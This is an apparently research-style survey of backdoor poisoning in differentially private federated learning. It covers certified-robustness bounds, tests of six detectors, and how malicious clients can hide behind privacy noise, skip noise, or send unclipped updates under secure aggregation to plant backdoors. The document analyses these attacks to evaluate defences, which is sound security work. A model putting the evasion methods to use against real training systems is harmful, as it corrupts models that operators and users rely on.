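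The CIFAR experiment of Xie and colleagues shows what the tight analysis could gain. Suppose the server picks each client with probability 0.2 for a single round and adds noise of $6S$ to the sum, and the two average confidences are 0.7 and 0.3. The general formula, with the published $\varepsilon$ of 0.145, covers two malicious clients. The tight analysis uses the shift an attacker can actually cause, which is $S$ for each malicious client the server picks. With $k$ malicious clients, the shift averages $0.2kS$, and the prediction is safe for $k$ up to 15. If the attacker hijacks existing clients instead of adding new ones, the general formula covers one malicious client and the tight analysis covers seven. Part of the gain comes from replacing group privacy, and part from the published $\varepsilon$ being a loose upper bound.

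The transfer is limited because the server must control which clients take part, which Xu and colleagues explain isn't possible in a system of phones. Sampling also adds much less privacy with only 200 clients, because each is selected often. The chance of selection was 10% or 20% in the image experiments above, compared with 0.26% for a record in the central experiment.

In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (October 2026), Rose and Oprea put the randomness into the data instead of the training. They train 1,000 to 10,000 models, each on a small random sample of the dataset with noise added to the pictures and sometimes to the labels, and the models vote. The certificate covers an attacker who alters a limited number of training examples, each by a limited distance, and who may also add a small trigger to the test input. Rose and Oprea calculate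 how far such an attacker can shift the vote using f-divergences, a family of measures of the difference between two probability distributions. The privacy profile in the May paper uses one member of this family.

Sampling accounts for most of the benefit. Suppose an attacker alters 200 of 10,000 pictures, each by a distance of 1. Noise on the whole dataset has to hide a combined change of $\sqrt{200} \approx 14$. A bag of 100 contains about two altered pictures, so its noise has to hide a change of only about 1.4. Rose and Oprea certified more than 45% of test predictions in the experiment on telling ones from sevens, with 2% of the training pictures poisoned. RAB, an earlier method that adds noise to the full dataset, gave no useful certificates above 0.5% poisoning. Rose and Oprea did not compare their certificates with group privacy, so the size of any gain over it is unknown.

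Much of this framework doesn't carry over to federated learning. Clients hold the data, so a malicious one can leave out the noise, and because it writes its own update, a limit on how far a picture may change doesn't constrain it. Sampling does carry over, with clients sampled instead of pictures. Xie and colleagues mention an existing method that trains several hundred federated models on different subsets of clients and takes a majority vote. With 200 clients and ten per model, about 38% of the models include at least one of nine malicious clients. If 90% of the models would vote for the right class without the attack, at least 52% still do. The method uses neither clipping nor noise, gives no privacy, and needs models that perform well after training on only ten clients.

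### What a keyboard's ε certifies

The first keyboard model with a formal guarantee predicted the next word for Spanish typists, and Google deployed it in February 2022. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) gives its privacy level as $\rho = 0.81$, in a variant of differential privacy whose parameter $\rho$ converts to $\varepsilon$ by

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho\,\ln(1/\delta)}$$

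With $\delta = 10^{-10}$, this gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 9.4. Xu and colleagues later trained more than twenty keyboard models with $\rho$ between 0.2 and 2, which corresponds to $\varepsilon$ between 4.5 and 15.6.

For one malicious client, the general formula requires $F_A$ to exceed $e^{2\varepsilon}F_B$ plus a small $\delta$ term. At $\varepsilon = 8$, $e^{2\varepsilon}$ is about nine million. If a keyboard model gives one word a 99% probability and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over 10,000 others, each of those has a probability of one in a million, which is about nine times too high to meet this requirement.

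The Gaussian limits from the previous section cover more malicious clients. The training method for the keyboard models adds Gaussian noise and doesn't rely on random selection of phones, so one client's push-to-noise ratio is $\sqrt{2\rho}$. The last column below uses this ratio for a prediction with confidences of 0.9 and 0.05.

| ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | F_A / F_B that the general formula needs for one client | Clients covered by the Gaussian limits |
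|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 8,000 | 2 |
| 0.81 | 9.4 | 160 million | 1 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 34 trillion | 0 |

Few next-word predictions are that confident. If the model gives the likeliest word a probability of 0.3 and the next one 0.1, the Gaussian limits cover no malicious clients at any of these levels. Even the entries of one and two assume that every phone respects the clipping bound and the participation limit. In this system the phone itself does the clipping and runs the timer, so a malicious phone could ignore both.

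An attacker who controlled 0.01% of the 4.2 million Spanish phones would have about 420. Extending the proof for the table's confident prediction to that many phones would take roughly 370 times as much noise. Xu and colleagues found that accuracy holds up if the number of phones per round grows in proportion to the noise, so a round would need 2.4 million phones, more than half of those available. Each phone would then take part in about every second round, which weakens the guarantee again.

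Google has published much smaller values of $\varepsilon$ for simpler tasks. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports $\varepsilon = 0.315$ at $\delta = 10^{-10}$ for a system that finds new words people type in US English. One user can then raise the probability of any result by at most 37%, plus $\delta$. But the system's output is a list of words, which is far easier to release privately than a model with millions of parameters.

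### What a missing certificate means

If the theorem's condition holds, no attack by that many clients can change the prediction. A prediction that fails the condition gets no certificate, but it may still be safe. Xie and colleagues measured how wide the gap between certified and actual robustness can be by attacking their CIFAR models. Two of the attacks search for the update that does the most damage to accuracy. The other two plant a backdoor or switch labels, and multiply the malicious updates by 100. The table shows the results at $\varepsilon = 0.53$, where the accuracy without an attack was 86.5%.

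| Malicious clients out of 200 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 37.8% | 11.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest accuracy under the four attacks | 86.5% | 86.7% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| The same without any defence | 65.5% | 58.1% | 54.4% | 51.2% |

With ten malicious clients, the certificate gives no guarantee, yet the worst attack lowers accuracy by less than two points. Some of this gap comes from loose accounting, as the calculations above show, and some from how the certificate models the attacker. For each test input, the proof assumes the malicious clients can use all their influence to change that one prediction. A real attacker sends one set of updates, which can't be the worst possible set for every test input at once.

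The measured figures overstate the models' robustness. Two of the four attacks relied mainly on the multiplication by 100, which clipping cancels. The attackers in the other two knew neither the honest updates nor the server's aggregation rule. Judging by the value of $\varepsilon$, training lasted only about three rounds, too few for small malicious changes to add up. Wang and colleagues got backdoors past clipping by using rare inputs and letting small changes add up over hundreds of rounds. The true robustness of these models at ten malicious clients therefore lies between 0% and 85%, and only stronger attacks or tighter proofs can narrow the range.

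## Why does the noise make malicious updates harder to detect?

The proofs cover only a few malicious clients, so an operator who expects more needs another defence, commonly a detector that discards suspicious updates. Detectors work only if malicious updates differ measurably from honest ones. When clients add privacy noise to their own updates, the updates differ from each other mostly at random, which hides the differences that would expose an attacker. The noise hides them even at levels far too low to stop the backdoor.

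Noise makes malicious updates harder to detect when the server receives individual updates that already contain noise, as under local differential privacy or when clients run DP-SGD. A server that adds the noise itself can inspect the updates before adding it, as FLAME does.

### What detectors compare

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no weighted average of the updates withstands even one malicious client, a weakness that model replacement exploits. Two malicious clients can also defeat a server that instead picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One sends an update far from the rest, which pulls the average towards it, and the other sends an update at the new average.

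Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, avoids this by ignoring distant updates. With $m$ clients in a round, $k$ of them malicious, it gives each update the score

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{closest}(i)} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j\rVert^2$$

where $\text{closest}(i)$ contains the $m-k-2$ updates nearest to $\Delta_i$. With 30 clients and six attackers, that is 22 updates. Krum uses only the update with the lowest score, and the variant Multi-Krum keeps several low-scoring ones.

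FLAME compares the angles between updates instead. Multiplying an update by 100 changes its length but not its direction, so an attacker can't disturb the comparison by scaling. FLAME also accepts only a group that contains more than half of the clients, and treats everything outside it as an outlier, however many kinds of outlier there are. This rule is meant to avoid a weakness in earlier detectors, which sorted the updates into two groups and threw out the smaller one. An attacker can evade these detectors by planting several backdoors at once, or by having some of its clients send random updates, so that a backdoored update lands in the same group as the honest ones.

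*FreqFed* (Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2023) uses the discrete cosine transform to rewrite each client's weights as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Most of the energy in a network's weights lies in the low frequencies, and networks learn low frequencies first, so Fereidooni and colleagues expect a backdoor to show up there. FreqFed keeps only the lowest-frequency values, about an eighth of the total, then groups the clients by angle and averages the largest group. Another detector, MESAS, combines six statistics, including distance and angle.

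Two detectors look at how the submitted models behave. *DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) estimates what kind of data each client trained on. The last layer of a classifier has one unit for each possible answer, and training on many examples with the same label changes that label's unit most, so a client that concentrates on its backdoor submits a lopsided update. DeepSight also compares the models' predictions, groups similar models and rejects groups in which it has flagged many members. It then clips the remaining updates. An attacker who trains hard on the backdoor risks rejection, while one who trains lightly has too little effect and can't compensate by scaling up the update, because of the clipping.

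*FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) has clients test each other's updates. Sending one client's raw update to another could leak data, so the server blends similar updates into representative models. The testers report how much each blended model improves or worsens the loss on every class. The server ranks the models by the result for their worst class and keeps the updates that went into the better half. Because testers may lie, the server also filters their reports.

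### The geometry of noisy updates

Suppose two clients have updates $u$ and $v$, each of length 1, for a model with $d = 1{,}000{,}000$ parameters. Each client adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ per coordinate, giving $u + z_1$ and $v + z_2$. Each noise vector has length very close to $s\sqrt{d}$, so at $s = 0.1$ the noise is about 100 times as long as the update.

Distances and angles both depend on the inner product of the two noisy updates:

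$$(u+z_1)\cdot(v+z_2) = u\cdot v + u\cdot z_2 + v\cdot z_1 + z_1\cdot z_2$$

A detector that compares two noisy updates, $u+x$ and $v+y$, computes $(u+x)\cdot(v+y) = u\cdot v + u\cdot y + x\cdot v + x\cdot y$, where $x$ and $y$ are noise with standard deviation $s$ in each coordinate. The useful term is $u\cdot v$, which is 1 when two malicious clients send the same unit-length update. The two middle terms fluctuate by only $s$ each. The last term is the sum of $d = 10^6$ random products, each with standard deviation $s^2$, so it fluctuates by $s^2\sqrt{d}$.

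| | s = 0.01 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the noise on each update | 10 | 100 |
| Inner product of two identical malicious updates, without noise | 1 | 1 |
| Random fluctuation of the inner product | 0.1 | 10 |

At $s = 0.01$, the noise is already ten times as long as the updates, but the inner product of the two malicious updates still stands out by ten standard deviations. Thirty clients form 435 pairs, and the highest inner product among them would reach only about three standard deviations by chance. At $s = 0.1$, the malicious pair's inner product of 1 is a tenth of a standard deviation. Chance produces inner products of about 30 in some pairs, so the malicious pair no longer stands out.

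The signal and the fluctuation are equal when $s = d^{-1/4}$, which is about 0.03 for a model with a million parameters and 0.01 for one with 100 million. Less noise is therefore enough to hide an update in a larger model.

Noise affects the backdoor much less than it affects a pairwise comparison of updates. Suppose six of 30 clients send the same malicious update of length 1. When the server adds up all the updates, these six move the sum 6 units in the attackers' direction. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{30}$, which is 0.55 at $s = 0.1$, so the push is about eleven times as large as the noise. To match the push in a single round, $s$ would have to be about 1.1. When $s$ is between 0.03 and 1.1, the noise hides the malicious updates from a pairwise comparison but is smaller than their combined push on the model.

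The noise spreads over a million directions, and the detector has to search all of them because the attacker's direction is unknown. If the direction were known, the server could measure how far each update points that way, and the noise would change that measurement by only $s$. At $s = 0.1$, the signal would be ten times the noise. A detector with a good guess about the harmful direction can therefore find malicious updates even when there is too much noise to find them by comparing clients with each other.

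### Why an update without noise can look the most normal

An attacker who controls its device can also leave the noise out. A rule that uses distances then scores the attacker's update better than the honest ones, because it is closer to them than they are to each other. At $s = 0.1$, the squared distance between two honest updates is about $2s^2d = 20{,}000$, because both carry noise. It is about 10,000 between an honest update and one without noise, and 0 between two identical updates without noise.

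With six such updates among 30, the nearest 22 neighbours of a malicious update are the other five malicious ones and 17 honest ones, which gives a Krum score of

$$5\times 0 + 17\times 10{,}000 = 170{,}000$$

An honest update's nearest neighbours are the six malicious ones and 16 honest ones, for a score of

$$6\times 10{,}000 + 16\times 20{,}000 = 380{,}000$$

Krum ranks updates with low scores first, so all six malicious updates rank ahead of the honest ones. Even a single malicious update without noise would rank first, because it is nearer to every honest update than the honest updates are to each other.

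Krum's own theory rules out this much noise. Blanchard and colleagues guarantee that the rule works only if

$$\eta\,\sqrt{d}\,s < \lVert g\rVert$$

where $g$ is the true gradient and $\eta$ depends on the numbers of clients and attackers. For 30 clients and six attackers, $\eta$ is about 13. With a gradient of length 1 and a million parameters, $s$ would have to be below 0.00008. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) restates this condition for training with privacy noise, and a later section takes up the guarantees that other rules can give.

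When a defence compares the angles between updates, the result depends on its grouping rule. The six malicious updates point the same way, while the honest ones are nearly at right angles to each other and to the malicious ones. FLAME only considers groups with more than half of the clients, which six clients can't form by themselves. A rule without this requirement could treat the six malicious updates as the core of the honest population.

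### Testing six detectors

Li and colleagues measured these effects in the DP-SGD federations described in earlier sections. Each federation had 120 clients, 30 of which took part in each round. By default, six of the 30 were malicious, and half of each malicious client's data carried the backdoor. The detectors were Multi-Krum (called Krum below), FLAME, FreqFed, MESAS, DeepSight and FLShield. Krum needs an estimate of the number of attackers, and Li and colleagues gave it the true number.

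One study compared two kinds of attacker. The first poisons its data but can't change the privacy code on the device, so its updates carry the prescribed noise. The second skips the privacy protocol and sends its updates without the noise.

The attack success rate alone can't show whether a detector works, because a detector that discards honest and malicious updates alike may also lower it. Li and colleagues therefore recorded the shares of malicious and honest updates that each detector kept. The table gives their results on the MNIST digits at $\varepsilon = 5$, with six attackers and clients that held different mixtures of digits. A failed backdoor still has a success rate of about 10%, probably because a tenth of the test images show the attacker's target digit anyway.

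| Detector | Followers: attack success | Followers: malicious / honest updates kept | Skippers: attack success | Skippers: malicious / honest updates kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | – | 99.95% | – |
| DeepSight | 96% | 100% / 100% | 11% | 4% / 100% |
| FLAME | 69% | 37% / 59% | 11% | 2% / 70% |
| Krum | 77% | 36% / 57% | 99.99% | 98% / 42% |
| FreqFed | 12% | 7% / 69% | 100% | 98% / 42% |
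| MESAS | 80% | 88% / 78% | 99.8% | 89% / 95% |
| FLShield | 82% | 37% / 40% | 92% | 45% / 44% |

DeepSight and FLAME caught almost all the skippers, while Krum and FreqFed kept 98% of them and threw out more than half of the honest updates. The distance calculation predicts Krum's result, but FreqFed's is harder to explain. The shares show that it kept 16 of the 30 updates, ten of them honest, so it didn't simply treat the six skippers as the majority. The accepted group may have grown around the skippers' tight cluster.

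A detector that keeps the wrong updates is worse than no detector, because removing honest clients increases the attackers' share of the average. If six of 30 clients are attackers and the detector keeps all six but only 16 clients in total, their share rises from 20% to 37.5%. With only two skippers, attack success was 89% without a detector, 95% with Krum and 99.6% with FreqFed.

DeepSight, by contrast, removed 96% of the skippers' updates but none of the followers'. Noise adds about the same energy to every unit in the last layer, which probably makes a client that trained on one label look as though it had trained on many. DeepSight also did worse when there were fewer skippers. With two instead of six, it kept 73% of their updates, and the attack succeeded 68% of the time.

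Against both kinds of attacker, FLShield kept roughly the same share of malicious updates as honest ones. It discards about half of the updates by design, and with noise on all of them, it chose which half almost at random. At $\varepsilon = 1$ with six followers, accuracy was 79% without a detector and 11% with FLShield, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

### How much noise hides an attacker?

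More noise should hide malicious updates better, and on MNIST it did. The next table shows how three detectors performed against six attackers that followed the protocol, at different privacy levels. Each cell gives the share of malicious updates kept, the share of honest updates kept, and the attack success rate.

| ε | Krum | FLAME | FreqFed | Attack success without a detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
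| 10 | 23% / 60%, 41% | 10% / 76%, 13% | 6% / 77%, 11% | 97% |
| 5 | 36% / 57%, 77% | 37% / 59%, 69% | 7% / 69%, 12% | 97% |
| 1 | 41% / 56%, 42% | 41% / 56%, 65% | 42% / 56%, 61% | 77% |

At $\varepsilon = 10$, FLAME and FreqFed still detected most malicious updates. At $\varepsilon = 1$, all three detectors did little better than a random choice of 16 updates, which would keep 53% of the malicious updates and 53% of the benign ones. The attack's success against Krum fell again at $\varepsilon = 1$ because the noise had weakened the backdoor itself.

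Li and colleagues needed a noise multiplier of 10.7 for $\varepsilon = 5$ and 45 for the stricter $\varepsilon = 1$. The fluctuation of an inner product grows with the square of the noise, so it was about 18 times as large at $\varepsilon = 1$ as at $\varepsilon = 5$.

FreqFed was the last of the three to stop detecting the followers. Gaussian noise stays evenly spread after a cosine transform, so keeping an eighth of the values keeps only an eighth of the noise energy. If the useful part of an update lies mostly in the low frequencies, discarding the rest makes detection easier. This explanation fits the results, although Li and colleagues didn't test it.

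Attackers are also harder to detect when honest clients' data differ. When every client held the same mixture of digits at $\varepsilon = 5$, FLAME kept only 2% of the followers' updates and their attack failed. When clients held different mixtures, it kept 37%, and the attack succeeded 69% of the time. Whether privacy noise of a given strength hides attackers can therefore depend on how much the clients' data vary.

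Li and colleagues also measured the distances and angles between updates directly. Without differential privacy, attackers' updates pointed in similar directions and lay close together, while attackers' and honest clients' updates lay further apart. When the attackers followed the protocol, the cosines for all pairs were near zero and the ranges of distances overlapped. When they skipped the noise, their updates stayed closely aligned.

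The results for text show that noise doesn't always mask malicious updates. On Sentiment140, FLAME kept only 1% of the six followers' updates at every privacy level from $\varepsilon = 1$ to $10$. Krum kept 97% of them and 42% of the honest updates, so the poisoned updates looked more normal than the honest ones even with noise. The backdoor on this dataset used rare texts instead of a visible pattern, and the model was small, with two possible answers.

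### Noise as a fingerprint

A server that knows how much noise each honest client should have added can check each update for that noise. *Practical Differentially Private and Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds a defence on this idea. Clients use small batches of 8 or 16 records, so the noise vector is much larger than the gradient and an honest update looks almost like pure Gaussian noise.

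The first check concerns length. If each coordinate has noise of standard deviation $s$, the squared length of the update falls almost always within

$$s^2d \pm 3s^2\sqrt{2d}$$

For $d = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $s = 0.1$, the squared length is 10,000 ± 42, so an honest update has a length between about 99.8 and 100.2. An update of length 1 without noise fails this check, although Krum would have ranked it first. The second check, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, sorts the update's coordinates and compares their distribution with the expected bell curve. The server rejects the update if a deviation at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time by chance, so this test also rejects about one honest update in 20.

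The checks reject updates that lack the noise but accept any malicious update with genuine noise added. An attacker could also take a million values that follow the bell curve and try to arrange them in a harmful order. Xiang and colleagues argue that this would fail because there are too many orders to search, but their argument is weak because an attacker could use any harmful order, not just the best one.

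To catch attackers who add the noise, the server computes its own gradient from a small set of labelled examples, two per class, and takes its inner product with each update. This measures each update along a single known direction, so the noise disturbs the result by only $s$ times the length of the server's gradient. Adding up each client's scores over the rounds reduces the disturbance further. In Xiang and colleagues' experiments, the combined defence preserved accuracy with up to 90% malicious clients.

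Those experiments covered only attackers who wanted to ruin the model, and Xiang and colleagues left backdoors to future work. This matters for the second stage because an update that plants a backdoor can also improve the ordinary task, and so point partly in the same direction as the server's clean gradient. The method also requires clients to send an update after every training step, which takes much more communication than the usual practice of sending one after several passes over the data.

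Li and colleagues didn't include a check for missing noise among their six detectors. Such a check would probably have stopped the malicious clients that simply skipped adding noise, but not those that followed the protocol. Six protocol-following attackers among 30 clients are enough to plant the backdoor at $\varepsilon = 5$.

### The cost of countermeasures

Malicious clients that cooperate can use the noise to conceal their updates and still achieve nearly the full effect of an attack without noise. Averaged over the datasets and the six detectors, their attack success was 90.3%, compared with 57.5% for malicious clients that followed the protocol and 51.9% for those that skipped the noise. Results for the last two groups varied widely, with standard deviations of about 39 and 47 points. An attack that skips the noise tends to either succeed or fail almost completely, depending on which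 detector the server runs.

Li and colleagues tried several ways to stop the cooperating clients, and each of them had a price:

- **Adding noise on the server.** On MNIST, enough extra noise cut attack success from 99.91% to 42.45%, but it also cut accuracy from 88.24% to 11.18%, which is about the level of guessing. Honest updates suffer from both the clients' noise and the server's, while the attack suffers mainly from the server's.
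- **Dropping updates at random.** The server keeps only a random fraction of the updates in the hope of separating the cooperating clients. Attack success fell slightly as the fraction shrank, and accuracy fell more.
- **Setting a deadline.** Cooperation takes time. By Li and colleagues' estimate, an honest client needs about 5.9 seconds to train and send a mid-sized image model, and a cooperating one about 6.7. A cut-off at six seconds would leave honest clients a margin of less than a tenth of a second, and real phones differ in speed by far more than that. It would also favour people with fast devices.
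- **Reversing the detector.** Krum, FLAME and FreqFed kept more of the cooperating clients' updates than of the honest ones in some tests, so a server might try discarding what these detectors prefer. The pattern disappeared when Li and colleagues distributed the data differently.

Using less noise can improve detection. In their experiments on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 10$, the cooperating attack succeeded only 11–14% of the time against Krum, FLAME and FreqFed, and accuracy stayed above 90%. It still succeeded at least 99% of the time against the other three detectors. The privacy guarantee is also weak at this setting, because it allows a single training record to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

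Lowering the clipping bound from 10 to 1 at $\varepsilon = 5$ had a similar effect. Attack success against the same three detectors fell to 17–19%, probably because gradients shorter than the bound keep their length while the noise shrinks. But accuracy fell from about 91% to between 59% and 67%.

### How far do these results carry?

The evidence comes from small benchmarks, and Li and colleagues report a useful model only on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they chose $\varepsilon = 20$ to preserve accuracy, but with the cooperating attack and no detector the model labelled only about 27% of the pictures correctly. Ordinary training of the same kind of network gets around 90%. On Sentiment140, accuracy was mostly between 55% and 65%, and guessing would get 50%. An operator would be unlikely to deploy either model. The average of 90.3% therefore combines results from a working model with results from models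 that the privacy noise had already damaged.

Attackers made up 20% of the clients by default, far above the 0.1% or less that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical on phones. Lower shares weakened the cooperating attack, which needs at least two malicious clients in the same round. Li and colleagues also ran MNIST tests at $\varepsilon = 1$ in which the server picked clients at random. With 5% malicious clients, about half of the rounds included at least two, and attack success ranged from 21% to 72%, depending on the detector. With 10%, it ranged from 81% to 98%. In a federation of 20 hospitals, an attacker needs to control only two to reach 10%, so the attack is more realistic there than on phones.

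The privacy guarantee in these tests covers single records. Li and colleagues did not test the stronger local noise needed to protect everything a client contributes, leaving it for future work. With a noise multiplier of 1 and updates of length 1, $s$ would be 1, about thirty times the level at which pairwise comparison fails for a model with a million parameters. This noise would also weaken the backdoor more and reduce the model's accuracy further.

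Every detector tested relies on individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server, so the server can't use these detectors to catch clients that skip the clipping or the noise.

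## What happens when malicious clients skip the clipping or the noise?

With secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum of the updates, so it has to rely on each client to clip its own update and add its share of the noise. A malicious client can skip both steps. The other clients lose a little privacy if it skips the noise, but skipping the clipping lets it send an update large enough to outweigh all the others combined.

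### The distributed protocol, step by step

Kairouz and colleagues describe what each client and the server do in a round. For example, a round could have $m = 1{,}000$ clients, a model with $d = 1{,}000{,}000$ parameters, a noise multiplier of 1 and 16 bits per parameter.

1. The client clips its update to length $S$.
2. It flattens the update, which means spreading it evenly over all the entries. All clients flip the signs of the same randomly chosen entries and then multiply by a Walsh–Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$. The length stays the same, and a typical entry now has a size of about $S/1{,}000$.
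3. It expresses each entry in small steps, here of about $0.00024S$, and rounds up or down at random. Rounding can lengthen the update, so the client rounds again if the result exceeds a limit, here about $1.008S$.
4. It adds its share of the noise, drawn from a discrete Gaussian with standard deviation $S/\sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 0.032S$, or about 130 steps.
5. It replaces each entry with the remainder after division by 65,536 (the modulus) and adds its masks.
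6. The server adds up the masked updates modulo 65,536, and the masks cancel. It reads remainders above 32,768 as negative numbers, undoes the flattening and divides by 1,000.

The first five steps happen on the client's device. The numbers that leave the device look random whether or not the client clipped its update and added noise.

### What one unclipped update can do

With these settings, the server can read any total between about $-8S$ and $8S$ for each entry. The range has to be that wide because all 1,000 clipped updates might point the same way. Their sum would then have length $1{,}000S$, or about $S$ per entry after flattening. The noise adds about another $S$, and the largest of a million such entries is around $7S$. In Kairouz and colleagues' accuracy theorem, the range likewise grows with the combined length of all the clipped updates and the noise, apart from logarithmic factors.

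The arithmetic doesn't limit each client to a thousandth of this range, so one client can send an update of length $1{,}000S$ whose entries are all valid numbers. After division by 1,000, this update moves the model by $S$, whereas a clipped update could move it by only $S/1{,}000$. Model replacement therefore works again. It takes one round if the backdoored model is within a distance $S$ of the current one, and a few rounds if it is further away. With $k$ malicious clients, the maximum distance they can together move the model in a round rises from $kS/m$ to about $S$ or more, and including more clients in the round no longer reduces it.

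An attacker who only wants to stop the training can do so even more easily, by having one client send numbers chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 65,535. The total is then also uniformly random, whatever the other 999 clients sent. The server would notice, because the decoded sum would have a length of about $4{,}600S$, while an honest sum has a length of at most about $1{,}400S$. But it could not tell which client was responsible.

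The certificates also fail, because they need a bound on the effect of anything a client could send. In a distributed system, $\varepsilon$ bounds only the effect of an honest client's data, after that client has clipped its update. Honest clients keep this protection even when another client sends an unclipped update, because their own updates are still clipped and their noise still hides them. An operator can therefore publish a correct $\varepsilon$ without having a certificate against poisoning.

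### Clipping the total afterwards

The server can still examine the sum accurately despite the noise. In the example, the noise on the sum has a squared length of about $1{,}000{,}000S^2$, varying by about $1{,}400S^2$. If the honest updates partly cancel and add up to a length of $100S$, they raise the squared length by about $10{,}000S^2$, which is easy to detect. An unclipped update of length $1{,}000S$ doubles the squared length.

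Suppose the server then shrinks the total until the part that isn't noise has length $100S$. If the malicious update is at right angles to the honest sum, the two together have length $1{,}005S$, so the server multiplies everything by about 0.1. This leaves the attacker's part $99.5S$ long and the honest part about $10S$. The average moves by $0.1S$, mostly in the direction the attacker chose, which is a hundred times as far as one clipped update would move it.

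Clipping the total therefore slows an attack, and honest clients can undo some of the damage in rounds without an attacker. Clipping can't recover the honest contributions from the attacked round, because the server never received them separately. Discarding suspicious rounds protects the model better, but then any malicious client can block a round. An attacker can also send a shorter update that keeps the total within the usual range.

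Adding more noise doesn't help much either. To match a push of $1{,}000S$ in a single round, the noise would have to be 1,000 times as strong as planned. In tests by Li and colleagues, extra noise at the server ruined the model even though the attackers' updates were far shorter than an unclipped update can be.

### When noise shares are missing

Each client's noise has variance $\sigma^2S^2/m$, and the variances add up to the planned $\sigma^2S^2$. If a fraction $a$ of the clients adds no noise, the total variance falls to $(1-a)\sigma^2S^2$. The standard deviation is then multiplied by $\sqrt{1-a}$, and $\varepsilon$ by roughly $1/\sqrt{1-a}$. If 10% of the clients add no noise, $\varepsilon$ rises by about 5%, and if half of them add none, it rises by about 41%.

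Malicious clients who cooperate with the server weaken the privacy guarantee as much as if they had skipped the noise, even when they add it, because they can tell the server which numbers they drew and the server can subtract them from the sum. The guarantee can therefore depend only on the noise of honest clients, which the attackers never learn and can't remove.

Malicious clients gain little by leaving out their share of the noise. If ten of 1,000 clients do so, the noise on the sum of the updates is about 0.5% weaker than planned, so their poisoned updates stand out about 0.5% more. Skipping the clipping can make those updates a thousand times larger.

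Shares also go missing when an honest client's phone loses its connection or runs low on battery. *Taming Client Dropout and Improving Efficiency for Distributed Differential Privacy* (Jiang, Wang and Chen, 2022) measured this effect on an image classifier trained by 100 clients, 16 per round, whose availability followed records from real phones. The operator had planned for $\varepsilon = 6$, but training ended at 8.6. When 40% of the clients dropped out of every round, two models ended at 8.2 and 8.3.

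Their system, Hyades (later renamed Dordis), has every client add more noise than needed and then removes the surplus. Suppose the server selects four clients, the target total noise variance is 1, and the system must tolerate up to two dropouts. Each client adds three separate pieces of noise with variances 1/4, 1/12 and 1/6, which total 1/2.

| Clients that drop out | Pieces that the server removes from each remaining client | Variance left per client | Total variance |
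|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/12 and 1/6 | 1/4 | 4 × 1/4 = 1 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 |
| 2 | None | 1/2 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 |

To remove a piece of noise, the server needs only the short random seed that generated it. Clients give each other encrypted shares of their seeds in advance, so the server can recover a seed even if its owner drops out partway through. A dishonest server could pretend that nobody dropped out and remove too much noise. To prevent this, each client that sends an update also signs the round number, and the others check the signatures before they reveal any seeds.

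Malicious clients need a separate allowance, because their noise can't count at all. Jiang and colleagues multiply the variance of every client's noise by

$$\frac{t}{t - T_C}$$

where $T_C$ is the number of malicious clients to allow for and $t$ is the number of clients that the aggregation protocol needs in order to finish, which must be more than two thirds of those selected. With 100 clients, $t = 67$ and one malicious client, the variance rises by 1.5%. With 20 malicious clients it rises by 43%, and the standard deviation by about 19%.

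Hyades was at most 0.9 percentage points less accurate than a version that didn't replace missing noise. Before the researchers sped up the whole system by running its stages in parallel, rounds took up to 34% longer when nobody dropped out and 12–19% longer when 10–30% of clients did. The paper assumes that few clients collude with the server, and points out that even 1% of Apple's two billion devices would be 20 million. That argument doesn't apply to a group of 20 hospitals, where one colluding member is 5%.

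*Distributed HDMM* (Sedimo, Lashua and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar allowance for statistical queries such as census tables. If up to a fraction $\theta$ of clients may be corrupt, each client multiplies its noise variance by $1/(1-\theta)$. If $\theta = 0.3$ and no client is corrupt, the error is about 20% larger than necessary. In the paper's tests at $\theta = 0.05$, the error nearly matched that of a trusted server, while local differential privacy had about ten times as much.

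The extra noise protects honest clients' data but not the result. Sedimo and colleagues state that corrupt clients can make the answer wrong by leaving out their noise or sending garbage, and suggest adding cryptographic checks on what clients send. Some other recent designs leave such behaviour out of scope. *DP-HYPE* (Liebenow, Peinemann and Mohammadi, 2025) has organisations vote on training settings such as the learning rate, with each adding a share $\sigma^2/n$ of the noise variance for $n$ clients. Its guarantee assumes that clients follow the protocol, even if they try to learn about others' data, so it doesn't cover an organisation that leaves out its noise or casts extra votes.

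### Why a length check on the noisy update is too loose

A system that can test a hidden vector's length could apply the test to the noisy vector that the client sends. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023), which describes a design with several servers, points out that a vector with Gaussian noise has a bounded length with high probability, so the servers can check that the length is within the bound. However, the size of the bound is a problem.

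In the example, each honest client adds noise of $0.032S$ to each of a million entries, and this noise has a length of

$$0.032S \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 32S$$

A clipped update adds almost nothing to the length of an honest client's noise, because the lengths combine as $\sqrt{32^2 + 1^2} \approx 32$. The check must therefore accept vectors of length $32S$, or it would reject honest clients. A malicious client can leave out the noise and send a poisoned update of that length, which pushes the model 32 times as far as a clipped update would. Ten such clients in a round of 1,000 can together move the average by about $0.32S$, whereas clipping would have limited them to $0.01S$.

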